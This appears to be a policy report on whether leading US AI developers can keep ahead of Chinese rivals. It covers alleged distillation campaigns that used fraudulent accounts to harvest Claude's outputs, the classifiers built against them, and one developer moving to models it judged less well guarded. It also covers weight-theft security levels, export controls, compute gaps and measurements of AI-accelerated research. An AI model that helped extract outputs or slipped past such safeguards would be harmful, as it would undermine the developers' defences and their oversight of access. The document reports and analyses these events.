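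Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, software tool use, and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

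The numbers were much larger by September, when a threat report from Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests |
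| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, help with processing training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Answers to its users' conversations and coding sessions |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customer requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training. If so, some people were unknowingly judging Chinese models by an American model's answers.

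On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of similar campaigns. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies added that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. The figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had said from the start. The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. At the end of the month, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

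China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" in a statement quoted by EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman described the claims as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The six companies didn't respond to requests for comment.

It is unclear whether the Chinese distillation campaigns legally count as theft. American developers routinely distil their own models, and Toner describes the campaigns as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, because it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over downloading pirated books.

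Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind the totals. The agencies' agreement makes the accusations more credible, though some of their information may come from the same American companies. The most independent evidence is from China. For Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The practice is therefore well established, but the number of exchanges and each company's conduct are still only alleged.

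### How much distillation explains

Toner's testimony contradicts the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. She finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubts that this is the main reason they keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including Chinese researchers' own innovation.

Lambert tried to estimate the benefit in February. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, his team had trained the open model Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens of this type. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model but probably wasn't crucial. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

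The September totals weaken that conclusion. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But an exchange doesn't always produce new training data for a student model. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

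If distillation were the main thing keeping followers close, the lag should have fallen sharply as the campaigns grew. The total in Anthropic's September report is more than ten times the February total, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Over roughly the same period, the measured lag rose and fell with individual releases and showed no clear collapse. This pattern fits Toner's view better than the agencies', but it doesn't prove that distillation is unimportant, because faster progress by the leaders could have hidden some of the benefit.

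Distillation may be one way that followers train their models on the kinds of problems in public tests, where open models look closest to the leading ones. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that it lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, Anthropic found in its experiments that a model trained on copied reasoning also improves on subjects that the copied exchanges hardly cover.

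Distillation probably saves followers weeks or a few months on the abilities they target, and less on others. No published experiment measures this directly. To measure it, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the leader's answers, then compare the difference in ability with the leader's rate of progress.

Followers can also use a leading model to help develop their own. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs, and that SenseTime used it to write software for distillation. A follower that does this gains some of the speed-up that was supposed to widen the leader's lead. This may come to matter more than distillation as AI does more of the research.

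### Whether the defences have worked

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude. The company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive.

Reasoning is the most valuable part of an answer for a distiller because it shows how to reach the result. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's test of the effect of hiding that reasoning. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in a software benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore raised the student's failure rate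 by almost half, but the student kept most of its ability.

Gan's simplified formula gives a rough estimate of how much a 90 per cent cut in distillation could extend a lead. In Gan's example, the catch-up time would rise from about 12 months to about 25 if all the copying were distillation, but only to about 14.5 if distillation were a third of the copying.

Those figures apply only if every leading developer makes that cut. Anthropic reports that when Zhipu failed to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks because the conversations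 may come from real customers.

Defence also costs money. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing. A company with a smaller market share might find that revenue harder to give up.

We can't yet tell from the measured lags whether the defences have slowed anyone. Moonshot had probably collected most of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before Anthropic's announcement, because it released the model only 11 days later. Models that developers train entirely after October 2026 will be a fairer test.

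### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: knowing that a method works

A follower can save a lot of time by learning that something is possible. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published graphs showing that the model's maths scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, but it kept the method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

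OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days later and released R1 after 130 days. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, against 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. The press had reported on a forerunner of o1 in November 2023, so OpenAI had worked on the approach for at least ten months before releasing o1-preview. DeepSeek matched the full o1 about four months after that release.

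Proof that a method works changes which research is worth paying for. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. At a 20 per cent chance of success, its expected value is $6 million, so a sensible manager would reject it. Once a rival has shown that the idea works, the chance might rise to 80 per cent and the expected value to $24 million. The follower can now commit its chips to the right problem, even though it has learned no technical secret.

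DeepSeek still had to find a method. Its paper reports that grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps didn't work well. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler approach, giving its base model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it mainly for getting them right. With no examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage, the experimental model R1-Zero improved its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

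Moonshot released a reasoning model trained with a broadly similar method on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. The timing suggests that any capable team that knew where to look could have found the idea.

American critics give a different account. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained some. University researchers soon reproduced the basic effect in very small models for a few dollars. The method therefore works without stolen reasoning, but this doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used some. So Just Security may be right that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", even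 if engineering produced most of R1's reasoning ability.

The o1 case suggests that a leader's example matters most to followers when the leader changes direction. Distillation helps a follower gain abilities when there are already many model answers to copy, whereas seeing a new type of model helps it decide which research to do next.

Leaders now publish much less about their methods. Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in an open paper in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. Followers take longer to work out methods that are kept secret, but they can still see what a product does once it is on sale.

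### Leaks and open-weight releases

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Stanford researchers soon showed what outsiders could do with such weights by turning the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot that behaved in many ways like OpenAI's own. They trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600.

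The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers posted a model online. Neither leaked model was the best in the world. LLaMA was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Mistral described its leaked model as old.

Deliberate releases soon mattered more than leaks. Meta let companies download Llama 2 in July 2023, and that November the Chinese start-up 01.AI released a model that used Llama's design with weights 01.AI had trained itself. Open-weight release thus passed know-how from a leading American company to Chinese followers.

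By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so open releases now mainly passed capabilities from one follower to another. Moonshot, for instance, based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek's V3. Each Chinese release raises the starting point for the other followers, and American developers can read the accompanying papers too. This sharing helps explain why so many developers are close together behind the leaders, but it explains little of how the best follower stays close to the best closed model. American restrictions on access do nothing to stop the sharing, because the followers publish the weights themselves.

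### Theft and the security of model weights

Stealing the weights would give a follower everything that distillation leaves out. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. At one gigabit per second, a four-terabyte file takes about nine hours to copy. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying takes about a year, and the thief has to avoid detection the whole time.

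The cases Toner lists all involve other kinds of secret. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied large amounts of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips, and had founded a technology company in China. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

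Ding's conviction is much firmer evidence than the distillation claims because prosecutors had to prove the theft in court, but it doesn't show that the theft helped China catch up. Stolen chip designs are of little use without access to an advanced factory, and Toner notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those. The Mercor data might help a developer sooner, since much of it is probably suitable for training.

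In 2024, researchers at RAND defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
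| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It said these did not cover state-backed programmes that target the company with new methods of attack. The protections are close to level three, in line with outside estimates for the industry. Security was one of Amodei's reasons for delaying Anthropic's next training run in November 2026, which suggests he still considered the company's security inadequate.

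AI could make any of RAND's security levels less protective than intended. The levels describe attacks partly by the number of skilled people involved, and agents such as those that broke into Hugging Face can replace some of those people. A criminal group with many capable agents might be able to mount an attack that once needed a government.

Theft probably explains little of the steady lag so far. A follower that regularly stole the best weights would sometimes catch up with the leader overnight, and public measurements show no such jump. But a thief might use stolen weights only in secret, so the absence of a jump is weaker evidence against theft by a government than against theft by a company that sells its models. Theft still threatens a future lead more than the other routes do, because a single success could erase years of advantage.

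### People who change jobs

Toner says that the most useful secrets about training a model are often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads between companies and countries. An engineer who remembers that a promising method failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any files.

Anthropic is the clearest example of capabilities spreading when employees leave. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021. It released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and by 2026 it was often in first place. California, where both companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees' freedom to move probably does a lot to keep American developers within weeks or months of each other.

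Some senior people have also moved to Chinese companies. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead AI research, and Tencent made the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist that December. Neither appointment is evidence of wrongdoing, since people are free to use their general skills in a new job.

DeepSeek shows that a follower can do without many such hires. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Staff movement therefore explains more about the gaps between American companies than about the gap between the United States and China.

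Toner recommends removing legal obstacles to closer vetting, which could prevent some deliberate theft. She also warns against measures that target immigrants in general, because foreign researchers contribute so much to American AI. A leading country that drove these researchers away could lose more knowledge than it protected.

### If the leader stopped selling access

A leader could stop nearly all direct distillation from its newest model by keeping that model private. Followers could still distil its older models, but those would become less useful as the leader advanced. Followers would also lose the leader's best AI as a research assistant. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling other companies access to its models for use in their software, because such sales are so basic to the business. Anthropic's decision to release Mythos Preview only to selected partners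 shows that a developer can at least delay general sales of a particular model.

A company that withdrew its model to prevent distillation would gain little by acting alone, because followers could distil the best model still on sale. If the withdrawn model were two months ahead of that one, followers would lose access to two months' progress. Preventing distillation of a whole country's models would require all the leading companies to withdraw theirs, and each would gain customers by being the last to do so.

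Capabilities could still reach followers if the leader kept its model private. The model's weights could be stolen, and secrecy would make them a more valuable target. Employees could leave with what they knew, although they would know less if AIs did most of the research. Even without seeing the product, followers might learn that a new method worked, for example from a former employee or from an unexplained advance in the leader's other technology.

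Followers would also continue their own research. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41 per cent worked in China in 2025 and 34 per cent in the United States, according to EconoTimes. The reasoning methods of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that Chinese teams can work much faster than the follower in Gan's baseline once they know which problem to work on. If they had to choose the problem themselves, they would have to run more failed experiments, each using chips that they already lack.

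## Evidence that leaders can pull away: chips, money and automated research

A follower can copy a training method and use it in all its data centres, but it can't use a chip that is running another company's experiment. Chips, and the money to buy them, are therefore the parts of a lead that are hardest for followers to copy. Chips and money would matter even more if AI took over AI research, because a developer could then use spare chips to run more AI researchers.

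### How large the gap in compute is

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company NVIDIA in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the former White House official Chris McGuire published for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire based his forecasts on a comparison of the two companies' announced product plans.

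They use total processing performance, the unit from the American export rules. It multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The unit leaves out memory, where China is also weak. Anthropic says that Chinese companies can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

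Huawei's share can fall while its output rises. If Huawei's output grew by half in 2027 and NVIDIA's tripled, Huawei's share would drop from 4 to 2 per cent.

Other American figures don't fit this estimate. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's, and that companies made more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude". Together these figures imply a ratio of 400 to 1, or 0.25 per cent, a sixteenth of the 4 per cent that Anthropic cited five months later. If NVIDIA's chips are four times as capable as Huawei's, Anthropic's figure implies that NVIDIA makes only about six times as many.

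Chip output is also a poor guide to what developers can use. NVIDIA sells to the whole world, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers use chips from NVIDIA and other Chinese companies as well as Huawei's. A separate study that Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions beyond those in force when Anthropic wrote, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That is less than half the 25-to-1 ratio that Huawei's 4 per cent suggests.

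### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In October 2022 the Biden administration added broad export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

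These rules can change quickly. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged the government to keep blocking H200-class chips, which are one generation behind NVIDIA's best. Six days later, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell H200s to approved customers in China.

Smugglers evade the controls by buying servers through companies in other countries and sending them on to China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is one reason to distrust precise figures for Chinese compute.

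Chinese developers can also rent chips in foreign data centres. This used to be legal, but since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required a licence for large-scale access. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

That is a fairly low limit. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million to train its V3 model assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. A cluster of 750 similar chips would need about five months to train that 2024 model.

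The News International also reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That sum would rent about 2,400 B300s, which are top Blackwell chips, for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each.

### The nine-month prediction

In late November 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese developers were slowing down. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, better defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule on rented chips could push its release to early 2027 or later. Tencent had also announced a delay, which an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development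 slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blamed on the chip controls.

The most repeated number, nine months, came from an internal estimate at DeepSeek. According to The News International, researchers there estimated in October that the company's lag could grow from between three and six months to nine if it lost all access to distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, put the number in a headline about Chinese models in general, but the estimate covers only DeepSeek, was reported without a method, and depends on a complete cut-off that hasn't happened.

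Nine months is also only slightly longer than some existing measurements. In May, American testers at CAISI had already put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. The increase the estimate describes is more interesting, because it means people at a leading follower think distillation saves them three to six months, which is at the high end of what the public evidence suggests.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times reports that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot's lag behind the leaders grows between releases, so its average lag exceeds its release-day lag by half the interval. Doubling the interval to 12 months would therefore add three months to the average, even if each new model were as close to the leaders on its release day as before. China's overall lag would grow less if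 other Chinese developers released good models in between.

### Money as a barrier

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures reported by Fortune in October. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. Amazon's plan for 2026 alone is about four times Alibaba's three-year total.

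Revenue could keep this gap open. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a flywheel in which better models earn more money, which pays for more compute. Todd found that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Todd asked whether that pace could continue.

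Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed, to about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the securities filing that Fortune described in November. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year. The company also made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

A company's spending lead lasts only as long as investors fund it. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in October. A government that thought its survival was at stake could spend without regard to profit, as Stalin did on the atomic bomb. But money alone wouldn't give China the machines to make the best chips.

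### Three companies' measurements of automated research

The most important new evidence for a growing lead comes from a METR study of Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

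Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

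METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and Anthropic has attributed the unusually large jump at Mythos Preview to human research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more for the cause of the acceleration than for the benchmark scores.

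OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had finished, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing code to serve models to users. These numbers show that agents are becoming more useful, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Staff may also have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do.

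Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed an above-trend score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

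| Developer and tester | Measurement | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tested by METR | Growth in benchmark scores, including unreleased models | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Only 1.4 times with all developers included |
| OpenAI, by its own count | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46%, up from 23% in seven months | Doesn't measure the speed of progress |
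| Google DeepMind, by its own count | Growth in an internal capability index | No significant speed-up | Its chief later gave AI more credit |

A year of measured acceleration at Anthropic has not yet given it a secure lead over Google, its nearest rival. Google was briefly ahead on Artificial Analysis's index in the autumn. If Anthropic had moved twice as fast for a year while Google stayed at its old pace, Anthropic should have pulled clearly ahead. Google's much larger supply of chips might have made up for slower research, and Anthropic's best models might not have been on the index.

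### How AI researchers could make compute compound

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. METR is confident that training compute hasn't grown faster than before, so software must account for the whole speed-up. If the two used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double.

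Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Making progress two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises her guess to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

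Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives chips more of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute for training finished models. He uses a formula in which *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute for experiments:

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

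If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the effect. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

The same formula shows how AI researchers could make a lead in chips more valuable. Suppose the leader has 11 times the follower's compute and both have equally good human researchers. The leader's software improves about 2.9 times (11^0.45) as fast as the follower's. If AI does all the research, labour depends on compute too, because each AI researcher needs chips to run on. Both exponents then apply to compute and add up to 1, so the leader's software improves 11 times as fast. A follower that stole the leader's weights would have an equally good AI researcher but could run only an eleventh as many copies and experiments.

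This is the mechanism behind Anthropic's claim that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". In Sytsma's model for RAND, it could make a technology lead grow by itself if it outweighs copying. The factor of 11 is only an illustration, because it applies a ratio between countries to a contest between companies and ignores both copying and the fact that discoveries get harder further ahead.

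Using AI for research is already expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A follower short of chips would have to ration its researchers' use of AI even if its models were as good as the leader's.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Faster coding speeds up research less if other parts of the work don't speed up too. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job takes 9/16 as long. Research then moves about 1.8 times as fast, and it could only double in speed even if coding were instant.

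Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, a figure repeated in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). METR researcher Thomas Kwa points out that if the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise total code output only so far. If engineers spent half their time on other work, output could only about double. Either the other work has sped up too, or much of the extra code is worth less than what people used to write by hand.

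Experiments are harder to speed up than coding, because a test that needs 1,000 chips for a week still needs them when an AI designs it. But AI can choose better experiments, or get the same information from smaller ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of compute for experiments would hurt a follower more than a leader, so it could slow everyone without closing the gap.

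### What withheld models hide

Outsiders can't see much of Anthropic's acceleration. The think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own tests of its Mythos models showed a new, steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Mythos could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate if one sees only the public scores. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

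Withholding models can therefore hide a change in how fast a leader is progressing, as well as part of its lead. If a leader holds back its best model for two months one year and six months the next, its research will seem to slow down, judging by its public releases, even if it hasn't.

A widening lead could also be hard to detect in the measured lags for 2026, because published lags already range from about two to ten months, depending on the method. Suppose a follower was six months behind in October 2025 and kept its old pace. A year later, it would have been nearly nine months behind if the leader had sped up to 1.9 times its old pace, and just under eight months behind if the leader had sped up to 1.4 times. Both lags fall within the published range.

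### The falling cost of catching up

Better software reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, which helps a follower with few chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months (plausible range: 5 to 14 months). In 2025 it found that the price of using a model of a given quality was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

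If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after about 28 months. If the developer's own compute also doubled every year, it would need about 17 months. Actual lags are much shorter, so followers must be gaining time by copying, or individual training runs must differ in compute by much less than 11 to 1.

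Cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself, because the leader gets the same savings and spends them on a better model. Cheaper training matters most where a fixed level of ability is enough. For example, if a certain level of hacking skill is enough to break into a power grid, the follower will eventually be able to afford a model with that skill, however far ahead the leader is by then.

China may also use electricity to make up for some of its disadvantage in chips. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's 72-chip system and used about four times the electricity. China can supply the extra power. Chhabra said it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American increase. But the Huawei system needs five times as many chips, and China is short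 of them.

In the longer term, China may learn to make the best chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet used it to make working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Goldstein says the American lead may be "evanescent" because it depends mainly on compute, which China is determined to obtain. That may be true over ten years, but a date of 2028 or 2030 still leaves the United States with several years of advantage, which is a long time if AI research keeps accelerating.

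### Observed so far, and extrapolated

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since late 2025, and at least two Chinese developers have delayed important models. But nobody has yet observed a lead in chips causing rivals to keep falling further behind.

Forecasts of runaway growth extrapolate from recent trends. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that the company's research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP adds that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress if each discovery becomes harder to make.

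Estimates of Chinese capability without American help are similarly uncertain. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. Measured lags reflect both. The restrictions of autumn 2026 may begin to separate the two by reducing the American contribution while Chinese developers continue their own work.

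| Reading | What a steady lead would look like | What a widening lead would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests | Stays near eight to ten months | Lengthens over several generations of models |
| Chinese models trained after October 2026 | Arrive on schedule and about as close to the leaders as before | Arrive late and further behind |
| Speed of research | Followers accelerate about as much as leaders | Only the leaders accelerate |
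| Compute for experiments | China's share holds steady or rises | China's share falls |
| Time between training a model and releasing it | Stays the same | Grows at the leaders but not at the followers |

The speed of research would give the earliest warning that a leader is pulling away, because rivals' lags lengthen only after it has done so. Research speed is also the hardest sign to check. METR needed Anthropic's permission to measure it there, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese developer.

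## How past forecasts about AI leads have fared

Some public predictions about AI leads are now old enough to check. Many of the best known are claims about the present that imply a forecast. For example, "China is two years behind" implies that Chinese developers will need two years to match the best American models available when the claim was made.

### Two years behind

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum in December 2023 that America was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up (Breaking Defense, 2023). In April 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, also said China was two years behind (Le, 2024). The next month, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the American lead at two to three years (Analytics India Magazine, *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*).

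DeepSeek's R1 proved Raimondo, Tsai and Schmidt wrong about language models. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind closed models when it came out in January 2025, so no closed model released before September 2024 had scored as high. A Chinese developer had therefore passed every closed model that was public when they spoke, within 14 months of Raimondo's speech, 10 months of Tsai's interview and 9 months of Schmidt's. R1 also roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was already in development in November 2023. That matters because the three might have been thinking of better models that American companies hadn't released.

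Raimondo may have meant chips, since a longer quotation in The Washington Times (2023) has her discussing the design of advanced semiconductors just before the line about China. That would make her estimate much more reasonable, because Chinese chipmakers were still well behind at the end of 2026.

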